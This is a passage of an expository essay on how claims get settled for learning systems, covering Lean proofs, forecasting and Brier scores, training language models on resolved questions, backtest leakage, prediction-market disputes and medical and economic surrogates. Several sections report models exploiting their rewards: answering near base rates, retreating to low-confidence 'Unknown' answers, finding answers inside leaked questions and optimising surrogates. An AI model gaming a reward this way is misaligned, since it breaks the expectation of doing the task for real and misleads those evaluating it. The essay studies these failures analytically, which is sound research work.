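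Real provers choose a target and look for a proof of it. That choice has to come from outside a logical inductor because, as Garrabrant and colleagues note, their algorithm doesn't "think about what to think about". According to Lean's website, humans use roadmaps to direct the work on Tau Ceti, a library that AI writes on top of Mathlib. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support formalizing mathematics on a large scale but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

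Choosing targets raises settlement density, but the size of a project is a poor guide to how much it settles. Rubinstein had nanoda check the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the Riemann proof depends. Nearly all of them were steps towards a handful of results, and a November 25 version of the proof needed only about 76,000 lines.

Software offers many more separate questions. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean and prove theorems about them. By November 9, a second agent had reviewed and accepted the work on 4,071 functions. People also learned things they had not known from the project, which produced 418 bug reports. However, the proofs concern the Lean copies, and only tests on tens of thousands of inputs connect each copy to the real program. A meter reading needs the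 same kind of connection to a drug's effect.

Bugs can also remain in whatever the proofs don't cover. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a program verified in Lean. The runs found no memory errors in the program's own code but exposed two bugs outside the part the proofs covered.

Even with chosen targets, coverage remains low. Andrews and Zhang's project has reached 16% of CPython. In pure mathematics, the vocabulary is often the obstacle, because nobody can prove a theorem in Lean before someone has defined its terms there. Browning and colleagues' 50 statements came from 207 papers published since 2020, and the share varied widely by field:

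| Field | Papers | Main theorem stated in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | 13 | 62% |
| Number theory | 50 | 40% |
| Algebraic geometry | 54 | 15% |
| Partial differential equations | 29 | 7% |
| Topological groups and Lie groups | 16 | 0% |

The team started with the easiest statements, so these figures partly reflect that choice. It placed 74 of the papers in the two hardest categories and stated none of their theorems. Proofs came quickly once the team published the 50 statements as a public challenge on August 17, 2026. By October 2, 40 of them had accepted formal proofs.

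A learner trained on such a record would get plenty of combinatorics and almost no Lie groups. It would also get mostly conjectures that turned out to be true, because people tend to formalize what someone has already proved. A trader who bought every statement that someone set out to formalize from a published proof would nearly always win, but that success rate would be little evidence of how often open conjectures are true.

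Selection also changes which guarantees apply. The provability induction guarantee for theorems of Peano arithmetic assumes a complete deductive process, and a process that lists only what people choose to prove is not complete. If nobody ever proves a theorem, and it doesn't follow by Boolean logic from the listed theorems, some plausible worlds will always make it false. For a market that relies on the list, that theorem has the same status as an independent sentence.

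## Predictions that resolve within days or months

Predictions about the near future are the empirical claims most like theorems for a learner's purposes, because anyone who waits a few weeks can usually find out whether a prediction was right. Forecasting platforms collect thousands of them. Metaculus users submit probabilities, while Polymarket users trade shares that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, the same contract that traders buy from a logical inductor. Researchers now also use such predictions to train language models.

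### From a question to a score

The procedure starts with a question about a future event. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by July 17, 2025. The question's writer also sets a resolution rule, which specifies the deciding source (here, an announcement by Ukraine's parliament), the date and the accepted form of the answer. This rule is a bridging statement because it connects something observable to the claim. The forecaster studies the information available at the time and states a probability. After the date passes, a *resolver*, which may be a person or a program, applies the rule and announces the answer, in this case Yulia Svyrydenko. A formula then scores the forecast against the answer.

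The usual formula is the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. The table shows the forecaster's expected score, given that belief, for four possible statements.

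| Stated probability | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

In general, stating r gives an expected score of 0.21 + (r − 0.7)², so any answer other than 70% makes it worse. A score is called *strictly proper* if only the honest probability gives the best expected score. The plain distance between p and y is not proper, because the forecaster would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, and so would do best to exaggerate.

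One outcome reveals little about how good a forecast is, however. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) points out that it takes many questions to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. If the true chance is 70%, the better forecast's Brier score leads by only 0.01 per question on average, but the difference on any one question shifts by 0.20 depending on the outcome. The expected lead reaches twice its typical error only after about 340 unrelated questions. A proof checker, by contrast, can tell a valid proof from an invalid one in a single run.

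### Training language models on outcomes

To train a model, researchers have it produce several forecasts for the same question, each with its own chain of reasoning. Once they have the answer, they score the forecasts and adjust the model so that it is more likely to reason in ways similar to those that produced the better ones. Successful lines of reasoning gain influence, much as successful traders do in a logical inductor.

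This takes a large supply of questions, and people write them slowly. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used a program to write yes-or-no questions from dated news articles. Chandak and colleagues generated questions with short free-form answers from about 248,000 articles. One language model drafted up to three questions per article and copied each answer from the text. A second model discarded drafts that the article didn't clearly answer, picked the best of the rest and rewrote any wording that gave the answer away. This left 52,183 questions from 745,000 drafts.

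*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from events as they happen. Every evening at 20:00, it gives a model 500 questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. The model must search the web at least once before it answers. At 20:30 the following evening, the system looks up the outcomes, scores the stored forecasts and updates the model.

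Two other groups used Polymarket questions and also trained the model to find its own evidence. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let the model search, read pages and consult economic data. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had the model forecast the same event on several dates, with more news available each time, and scored every forecast against the event's outcome.

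| Study | Model | Training questions | Time from forecast to outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | Days to several weeks | Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions fell from 0.247 to 0.179 |
| Chandak and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 52,183, plus 2,000 from Metaculus | At least a month from the latest article supplied | Better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a far larger model, on 302 new questions |
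| Han and colleagues | Three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters | 500 a day for 8 days, about a third of them unusable | One day | Accuracy, Brier score and calibration all improved |
| Afifi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,113 | 7 to 90 days | Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128; final Brier score 0.254 |
| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 events, 3,965 event-date pairs | Several dates before each outcome | Multi-option Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 |

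*Calibration error* is the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The last row uses a version of the Brier score that sums the squared errors over all the options. Under this version, spreading the probability evenly over K options scores 1 − 1/K, and an even spread scored 0.771 on this set of questions (*Forecast-Dojo*, 2026).

Part of the improvement in *Future-as-Label* may come from learning that most proposed events don't happen. According to Bosse and colleagues, only about 30% of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions resolve to yes, so someone who answered 30% every time would score about 0.21 without reading a question. If the 293 test questions followed that pattern, learning it could account for about half of the improvement. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewards based only on outcomes may encourage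 this kind of answer. The drop to 0.179 still goes well beyond what answering 30% every time would achieve.

Afifi and colleagues report that their model finished ahead of four commercial ones, including Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.256. But both scores are worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. The questions were hard, since the researchers kept only those that Polymarket's traders priced between 10 and 90 cents, but the market prices scored 0.189. When the models could see those prices, they scored between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat the market. Outcome training had improved the model's calibration without giving it much of the information that traders had.

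A proper score can also give a model little incentive to attempt an answer. In the score that Chandak and colleagues adapted for free-form answers, a forecast with zero confidence earns 0 points. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, given with 10% confidence, earns 0.01 points on average. Models trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. Adding a full point for a correct answer cut that share to about 4% and raised accuracy without worsening the calibration score. The choice among proper scores seems to matter less. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares several as rewards, and each led to better Brier scores and calibration on 965 new questions than the untrained model had.

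### Learning from single, noisy outcomes

Training models on resolved questions does not always work. In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) first trained a small model on school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One version earned rewards for coming close to the true answer. In a second version, Levy treated the answer as a percentage and replaced it with 0 or 100 by a coin toss weighted by that percentage, because with real events only the outcome can be observed, not its probability. After 512 examples, the first version gave the right answer about 75% of the time and the second about 65%, no better than a third version that earned rewards only for correct formatting. When Levy trained models on real resolved questions, they ended up answering 50% to everything.

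Part of the trouble may come from how the standard algorithm scales scores. It compares each forecast's score with the average of its group, then divides by the spread of scores in the group. Ye and colleagues prove that this division can move the target away from the honest probability. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model's forecasts lie close together around 70%. A small change in the forecast then alters the Brier score more than twice as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. Dividing by the spread removes that difference and so gives too much weight to the cases where the event happens. Training then pulls the forecasts towards 84%, and from there towards 93%. Turtel, Chandak, Ye and their respective colleagues all leave out the division. Levy kept it, and in a note added in October 2026 regrets doing so and says it weakens the thesis's outcome-based results.

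Levy got better results by rewarding forecasts for closeness to Polymarket's current prices, which are available immediately and don't have the randomness of individual outcomes. A model trained this way can learn the traders' judgement, but it also learns their mistakes.

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a forecasting model without using outcomes. The researchers examined 150 forecasting attempts on 30 live questions and found that attempts with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as those without. They therefore had another language model grade the search, the evidence and the reasoning, and trained a 35-billion-parameter model on those grades. Its Brier score on 229 questions from the ForecastBench benchmark was 0.151, against 0.198 for the original model and 0.184 for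 GPT-5.5. Part of the gain came from a new way of organizing the model's notes. The result suggests that a learner can do without outcomes during much of its training if someone already knows what good forecasting looks like. The researchers still needed the outcomes of the 229 questions to find out whether the grades had helped.

### Replaying the past

Four of the five outcome-trained systems in the table used questions that had already resolved, and only FutureWorld waited for outcomes. A language model learns from text collected up to some date, its *training cutoff*, and that text doesn't cover later events. Researchers can ask the model to forecast one of those events, show it only news from before the forecast date, and score the answer immediately. The model that Ye and colleagues started from came out in July 2025, and they trained it on forecasts dated from August 2025 to February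 2026, whose outcomes were all known when training began.

Settlement delay, which badly held back the one-share trader, almost disappears. But the supply of questions is limited to the period between the model's cutoff and the present, and Chandak and colleagues note that any fixed set of questions loses value as people move to models with later cutoffs. The period is also too short for outcomes that take ten years.

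Testing on past questions, or *backtesting*, also requires that nothing from after the forecast date reaches the model. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well search engines ensure this. They searched Google for pages dated before each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions opened, and had a language model examine the 38,879 pages returned. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

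The leaks occurred in several ways. The date filter let through a missile database that was first published in 2017 but had been updated by its owners to include launches up to 2023. An article from 2016 had a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Some pages displayed wrong dates. Other pages leaked information by omission. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, so a reader could infer that none had broken out by 2024.

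To measure the effect, the researchers had a model forecast 93 questions for which they had found a page with the answer. The model scored 0.244 with no documents and 0.242 with documents free of later information (lower is better). It scored 0.108 with documents that contained major later information or the answer itself. A developer who trusted the date filter would have mistaken a model with almost no skill for an excellent forecaster.

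*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes another leak, in which a model may recall the answer to any question that resolved before its training cutoff. Telling the model to ignore what it learned later doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge dates from after a given day. The cutoff isn't always known, either. Turtel and colleagues state that all their training events came after Qwen3's cutoff, but Chandak and colleagues note that Qwen3 has no official one. The test forecasts in *Future-as-Label* start in February 2025, two months before Qwen3 was released. The untrained model scored 0.247, which suggests that it remembered little.

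The choice of test questions can reveal their answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" If a test includes only questions that resolved by January 2024, this one can appear only if the answer is yes.

Leaks in training questions can harm the model as well as inflate its results. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected contained the answer in their text. When the researchers trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions, the model became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. After they removed the leaks, training improved the model, and 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than 30,000 with only the leaks removed. Settling questions correctly is therefore not enough. Training must also require the learner to earn its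 rewards in a way that still works when the question doesn't contain the answer.

Chandak and colleagues took their articles from a frozen news archive and excluded any from the last month before a question resolved. Afifi and colleagues searched the live web but blocked prediction-market sites, filtered pages by date and had a second model reject anything suspicious that remained. FutureWorld's one-day wait is slower but simpler, because nobody has published the outcome when the model makes its prediction.

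### Who decides what happened

Polymarket leaves the decision to an outside service called UMA. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) describes how someone proposes an outcome once the event has happened or the deadline has passed. The proposer has to put up money, which discourages false reports, and anyone may dispute the proposal during a set period. If nobody does, the proposal becomes final. Otherwise, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote.

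Few proposals are disputed. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, found disputes in 558 of the 140,582 events that Polymarket listed in October 2025, or 0.4%. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that about 1.5% of all UMA proposals are disputed and that votes take two to four days. Neither figure is an error rate, because wrong outcomes can go undisputed and correct ones can be disputed.

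Large sums can depend on how a single word is interpreted. In 2025, traders bet over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. He came to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and after disputes on both sides, the token holders voted that this wasn't a suit. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) describes a June 2026 dispute in a market on a peace deal, over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that the resolution process is open to manipulation.

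Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could predict from a market's rules alone whether it would be disputed. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes come mainly from confused events and conflicting reports, and that unclear wording plays little part. The suit and the peace deal suggest instead that a word can look clear until an event occurs that it neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes. If so, clearer drafting would help only if the author could foresee the event.

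The same researchers gave five models the evidence available before the vote in 259 disputed markets. The models' answers matched the final ruling in 71% to 90% of cases. Where they differed, there was no third source to establish which was right. That hardly matters to a forecaster who is paid according to the ruling, since they profit by predicting the voters. A model trained on the voters' rulings will learn any consistent preference they have, such as what they count as a suit.

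Automated resolvers are cheaper, and people have measured their errors. Bosse and colleagues had language models with web access write 1,499 questions and resolve them months later. Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro investigated each question, and Claude Opus 4.5 settled any disagreement. An expert then checked 100 of the answers, spending 13 minutes on each, and found four errors. Two answers were wrong, and the other two questions should have been annulled because the sources they relied on had not published the data. The researchers estimate the error rate at 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%.

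Some of these errors were systematic. The Gemini copies tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the rule allowed that source, so they would not have annulled any of the machine-written questions. The expert judged that about 4% needed annulling. Bosse and colleagues put the historical figure for Metaculus at about 8%, and note that even carefully edited questions on Polymarket, Kalshi and Metaculus often end in annulment or dispute.

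Random errors in 2% of answers do little harm. By the formula for noisy reports, the best forecast for an event with a 70% chance becomes 69%, and for an event with a 99% chance it becomes 97%, so the forecast shifts most where the learner should be nearly certain. Turtel and colleagues, who used a single model as resolver, argue that its mistakes can't reward the forecaster for influencing it, because it never sees the forecasts. This prevents collusion but not systematic errors.

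### Whether the skill carries over

Training on resolvable questions would be much more valuable if it also improved beliefs about other questions. Some evidence suggests that the skill extends beyond the exact kind of question used in training. Turtel and colleagues trained on machine-written questions and saw a slightly larger improvement on human-written Metaculus questions. Han and colleagues trained only on yes-or-no questions, and all three of their models then did better on multiple-choice and numerical ones.

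Chandak and colleagues tested whether training a model to forecast news also helps with questions that aren't about the future. Their model became better calibrated on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, two sets of exam questions, so the training had apparently improved its calibration more generally. But training only on free-form questions didn't improve performance on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions, even though those are also about the future. The researchers had to train on a mix of both kinds to improve performance there.

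They also measured consistency on questions running up to 2028, whose answers nobody could check yet, for instance by testing whether someone could make a sure profit by betting against a model's probabilities for related events. Training improved this measure by 44%. Earlier work had found that consistent models tend to forecast better, which gives the result some weight. But the evidence for that link comes from questions that did resolve, and a market with an empty deductive process also becomes perfectly consistent in the limit.

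Every direct test of transfer needs known answers, so it can compare only one kind of answerable question with another. Applying the result to questions that nobody will ever answer means assuming that they resemble the tested ones in the relevant ways. The exam results make this assumption more plausible for general habits, such as not claiming 95% confidence on thin evidence. They offer less support for particular judgements, such as how much weight to give an official's denial, which a model could learn from news questions and wrongly apply elsewhere. Even within forecasting, according to the 2026 survey, nobody has tested whether the gains reported by Chandak and colleagues hold up in betting with real money or in tournaments against experts.

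### Short-term predictions on the five measures

| Measure | Figures for short-term predictions |
|---|---|
| Settlement delay | One day in FutureWorld and up to 90 days in the Polymarket training set, plus two to four days for a disputed vote; almost none when replaying past questions |
| Settlement density | About 320 usable outcomes a day in FutureWorld; about 110 a day in the set made from five news outlets, many of them related |
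| Coverage | Only claims with a date and a public source; 64% of FutureWorld's questions had a retrievable outcome on schedule, and 11% of the drafts by Bosse and colleagues passed their filters |
| Settlement error | About 5% for an automated resolver, including missed annulments; disputes over 0.4% of Polymarket's events, with an unknown share of wrong rulings |
| Selection | Mostly events that reach the news: politics, crypto and finance make up 74% of the Polymarket training set, and about 70% of the questions by Bosse and colleagues resolved to no |

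## Outcomes that take years to observe

Some claims can be settled just by waiting for the outcome, but the wait takes years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a cancer drug on early evidence, such as shrinking tumors, and require its maker to confirm the benefit later. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* that confirmation took a median of 3.1 years. Researchers followed the participants in one Californian job-training trial for nine years. A school that shrinks its classes to raise pupils' adult earnings has to wait until the pupils are adults to find out whether it worked. Such outcomes give a learner few chances to correct itself, and people usually have to act before the first outcome is known.

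### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Few long-range forecasts are ever scored. Many are too vague to judge, and Open Philanthropy notes that a government agency may no longer measure the relevant quantity reliably when the date arrives. Some old forecasts are precise enough to check, though, such as a 1980 forecast, quoted in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000.

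Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and another 34 people in 1997. Both groups judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The forecasters chose probabilities from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points and spent about a minute on each country. The researchers counted forecasters as experts on a topic if they worked on it professionally.

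The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "base rate" columns show the score for answering every question with the share of events that eventually happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Horizon | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
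| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Scores get worse over longer horizons partly because more events happen in a longer period, so it is more informative to compare them with the base rate. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third lower than the base rate's at 5 and 10 years, but only about a tenth lower at 25. The nuclear experts still had half the base rate's error at 25 years. On average, they had given a 72% chance to the countries that went nuclear in that time and 9% to the rest.

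This is good but limited evidence that some long-range forecasts contain real information. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a chance. About half of the experts' lead at 25 years comes from India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only countries that became declared nuclear powers.

### Why early answers mislead

Suppose 1,000 questions open today, each about whether some event will happen within 100 days. For 300 of them it will, on dates spread evenly over the period. By day 50, 150 questions have resolved to yes and none to no, because any event that hasn't happened yet still might. A learner trained on those labels would assign 100% to every question. Counting the open questions as no would give 15%, which is also wrong. The labels give the correct figure, 30%, only on day 100, when the remaining 700 questions all resolve to no.

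A steady supply of new questions helps only if the record covers a much longer period than each question runs. If equal numbers of these questions open every day, then after 1,000 days 31% of all the labels are yes, which is close to the true share. If the questions run for ten years and the record covers eleven, 72% of the labels are yes.

Cancer drugs show a similar pattern. Of the 102 accelerated approvals that the FDA later confirmed, 34 were for uses in which the drug prolonged survival. Those took a median of 2.15 years to confirm, and the other 68 took a median of 3.70. The spread of times that Tibau and colleagues report implies that half of the first group had been confirmed after 2.15 years, but less than a quarter of the second. A count at that point would have shown that most confirmed approvals were for uses in which the drug prolonged survival, although the final share was a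 third. The FDA's withdrawals took even longer, a median of 3.82 years.

A training system can introduce this bias by discarding questions that are still open. Han and colleagues drop the roughly 36% of their next-day questions whose outcomes they can't retrieve on schedule. They regret the waste, since some of those outcomes could become available on later days. The loss can also distort what the model learns if some outcomes are more likely to be late than others. A weather service publishes a temperature whatever it is, so a delay probably does no harm. But suppose 30% of events happen and websites report all of them promptly, while posting nothing about half of the non-events. The system would then discard 35% of its questions, and the answer would be yes for 30/65 = 46% of the rest. Training on more questions of this kind would make the model more confident in the wrong figure.

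### Learning from questions that are still open

An open question still contains information, because we know the event hasn't happened so far. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. They developed survival analysis for cases like patients who are still alive when a study ends, and its standard method dates from a 1958 paper by Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier. The method divides time into periods and calculates the share of cases open at the start of each period that get through it without the event.

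For example, take 500 of the 100-day questions that opened 100 days ago and 500 that opened 50 days ago.

| Age of the question | Open at the start and observed throughout | Event happened | Share without the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 50 | 1,000 | 150 | 85.0% |
| Days 51 to 100 | 425 | 75 | 82.4% |

The newer questions count in the first row but not the second, because they haven't reached it yet. Multiplying the two shares gives 70%, so the event happens in 30% of cases, which is correct. Using only the labels (225 yes and 350 no) would have given 39%.

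A forecaster can learn in the same way. It states the chance that the event will happen in each successive period if it hasn't happened already, and gets a score for every period that has passed. The forecaster then gets some feedback every year on a ten-year question.

The correction assumes that newer questions behave like older ones and don't drop out for reasons connected with their answers. It also gives no estimate beyond the age of the oldest question. If all 1,000 questions had opened on the same day, the method would give 15% for the first 50 days and no estimate for the rest. Assuming the second half will go like the first gives 28%, which is close to the truth here. The same assumption would fail badly for a drug that does harm only after ten years of use.

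### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers shorten the wait with *surrogate endpoints*, early measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. Lowering someone's blood pressure brings no immediate benefit, but trials of earlier drugs ran long enough to show that it reduces heart attacks and strokes. Because of those trials, new blood-pressure drugs only have to be shown to lower blood pressure, as Ellenberg (1993) explains in *Surrogate endpoints*.

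Without that evidence, a surrogate can suggest that a harmful treatment helps. Some heart-attack survivors have frequent irregular heartbeats, and the CAST trial tested whether suppressing these would prevent deaths. It gave 755 patients one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 a placebo. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die, and the trial ended early, after an average follow-up of ten months. Other examples are fluoride, which *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* lists alongside this case; torcetrapib, which *Beyond Body Weight* describes; and rosiglitazone, which *Surrogate endpoints in trials* describes.

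| Treatment | Early measurement | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Encainide and flecainide | Fewer irregular heartbeats | More deaths |
| Fluoride for osteoporosis | Denser bones | More fractures |
| Torcetrapib | More HDL ("good") cholesterol | More deaths |
| Rosiglitazone for diabetes | Lower blood glucose | No cardiovascular benefit, and more hospital stays for heart failure |

Torcetrapib shows why a surrogate that worked for one drug may not work for the next. The extra deaths came from side effects unrelated to cholesterol, including higher blood pressure. A surrogate needs a bridging statement of the form "if this treatment improves the measurement, it helps the patient", and every new treatment can make that statement false in a new way. Even when surrogates correctly indicate that a treatment helps, they tend to exaggerate the benefit. Trials with a surrogate as their main outcome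 overestimate benefits by more than 40%, according to *Surrogate endpoints in trials*.

Later trials are supposed to test whether a drug's effect on a surrogate carries over to the outcome it stands in for, but they often measure surrogates too. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) note in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* that the confirmatory evidence for more than half of the FDA's accelerated approvals also rested on surrogates. They estimate that 178,708 patients in Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, got early access to cancer drugs through accelerated approval. Only 45% of them received a drug for a use in which trials have shown that it prolongs survival.

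### The surrogate index in economics

Economists often combine many early measurements into one prediction of a later outcome. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) use data from an experiment that show who received the treatment and what happened soon afterwards. They also use older records that show people's early and late outcomes, but not who received the treatment. They use the records to learn how to predict the late outcome from the early ones, make that prediction for everyone in the experiment, and compare the predictions for the treated and untreated groups.

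The method needs a fair comparison between those groups, which randomization provides, and two further assumptions. *Surrogacy* requires that the treatment makes no further difference to the late outcome among people with the same early outcomes and background. *Comparability* requires that early outcomes predict late ones in the same way in both sets of data. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes both as assumptions that the relationship between early and late outcomes stays the same, between treated and untreated people for surrogacy and between old and new data for comparability.

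Athey and colleagues tested the index on the job-training trial. In Riverside County, the program had raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers hid the data from the later years and predicted the effect using records from three other places.

| Early data used | Effect seen in that period | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
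| 3 quarters | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

Six quarters of data gave nearly the right answer seven and a half years early. But the researchers could tell that six quarters were enough, and three too few, only by checking against the later years of data they had held back. The surrogacy assumption can't be tested without the late outcomes of people in the experiment. Without that assumption but with the others, the six quarters of data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. The comparability assumption failed its test, although the estimate was still close. Athey and colleagues therefore propose building a library of indices that have already matched long-term results, so that evaluators of a new program could use an index that worked for similar programs.

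Other tests have found moderate errors. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) applied the index to nine long-running trials in development economics. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, perhaps because the early data missed some of the ways the programs worked.

The index can also err in the other direction. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that the index may fail even if the treatment's whole effect passes through the early outcomes. For example, website users with a lot of free time click more now and stay longer, so old records make an extra click look more valuable than it is.

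Online platforms have the most experience with such shortcuts, and that experience is fairly encouraging. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, gathered 26 experts, most of whom thought that early and late effects rarely have opposite signs. In 200 experiments at Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time. Two months is still short, though. When Facebook switched off some of its quality filters for a random group of users, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years.

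One expert also warned that an early measurement can stop predicting the later outcome once a team starts aiming at it. Activity on day 7 may predict activity on day 60 until somebody sends every user a notification every seven days. Training a model to score well on a surrogate likewise rewards whatever raises the score, even if it breaks the relationship that made the surrogate useful.

### Intermediate questions

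Forecasters can also ask questions that bear on a distant outcome but can be answered sooner. In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, two forecasters in 1997 both give North Korea an 18% chance of becoming a nuclear power within ten years. The first thinks the state has a 20% chance of surviving that long and, if it does, a 90% chance of getting nuclear weapons. The second reverses these two probabilities.

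By 2005 the state has survived, and the second forecaster looks much better on that question. But with survival nearly certain, the second forecaster's estimates imply about a 20% chance of a bomb, and the first's imply about 90%. North Korea tested one in 2006. Anyone who had used the intermediate question to decide whom to trust would have chosen the wrong forecaster, because the state's survival didn't show how likely a surviving state was to get a bomb.

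Researchers can also use early results to rate forecasters on questions that are still open. The 1997 group estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. For the first ten years, the proliferation experts gave an average of 5% and the others 13%. Nobody had used one by 2022, so the experts scored better. For the full century, however, the experts gave 40% and the others 42%, so preferring the experts barely changes the estimate. Their better score is also weak evidence of skill, because whoever gives an event the lower probability always scores better when it doesn't happen. If someone had used a nuclear weapon in combat by 2007, the experts' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

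### Slow outcomes on the five measures

| Measure | Figures for slow outcomes |
|---|---|
| Settlement delay | A median of 3.1 years to confirm a cancer drug and 3.8 to withdraw one; 9 years for the job-training trial; 25 years for the longest forecasts scored |
| Settlement density | Three new nuclear powers in 34 years of forecasts; nine trials in the development-economics test |
| Coverage | 80% of the 166 accelerated cancer approvals from 1992 to 2022 confirmed or withdrawn by August 2024 |
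| Settlement error | Benefits overestimated by more than 40% in trials with surrogate outcomes; positive effects underestimated by 0.05 standard deviations with the surrogate index |
| Selection | Drugs that prolong survival confirmed about a year and a half sooner than others; few online experiments with very large effects run for long, because teams end them early |

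## Experiments as a way to choose what gets settled

An experimenter picks a claim and creates conditions that will produce evidence about it, instead of waiting to learn from whatever happens to occur. By deciding who gets a treatment, the experimenter can also tell a cause from a correlation.

Suppose a drug raises the chance of recovery from 80% to 90% in mild cases of a disease and from 40% to 50% in severe ones. A hospital has 500 patients of each kind, and its doctors give the drug mainly to the severe cases.

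| Who decides | Patients given the drug | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctors | 100 mild, 400 severe | 58% | 72% | −14 points |
| A coin toss | 250 mild, 250 severe | 70% | 60% | +10 points |

Even if the hospital recorded every recovery correctly and treated ten times as many patients, the doctors' choices would still make a helpful drug look harmful. The records are good enough to predict outcomes, since a patient on the drug in this hospital does have a 58% chance of recovery, but they mislead anyone who wants to know what giving the drug would do. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) expresses the difference by writing the probability of a result *y* after an experiment as P(*y* | do(*a*)), where "do" means that someone brought *a* about instead of just observing it.

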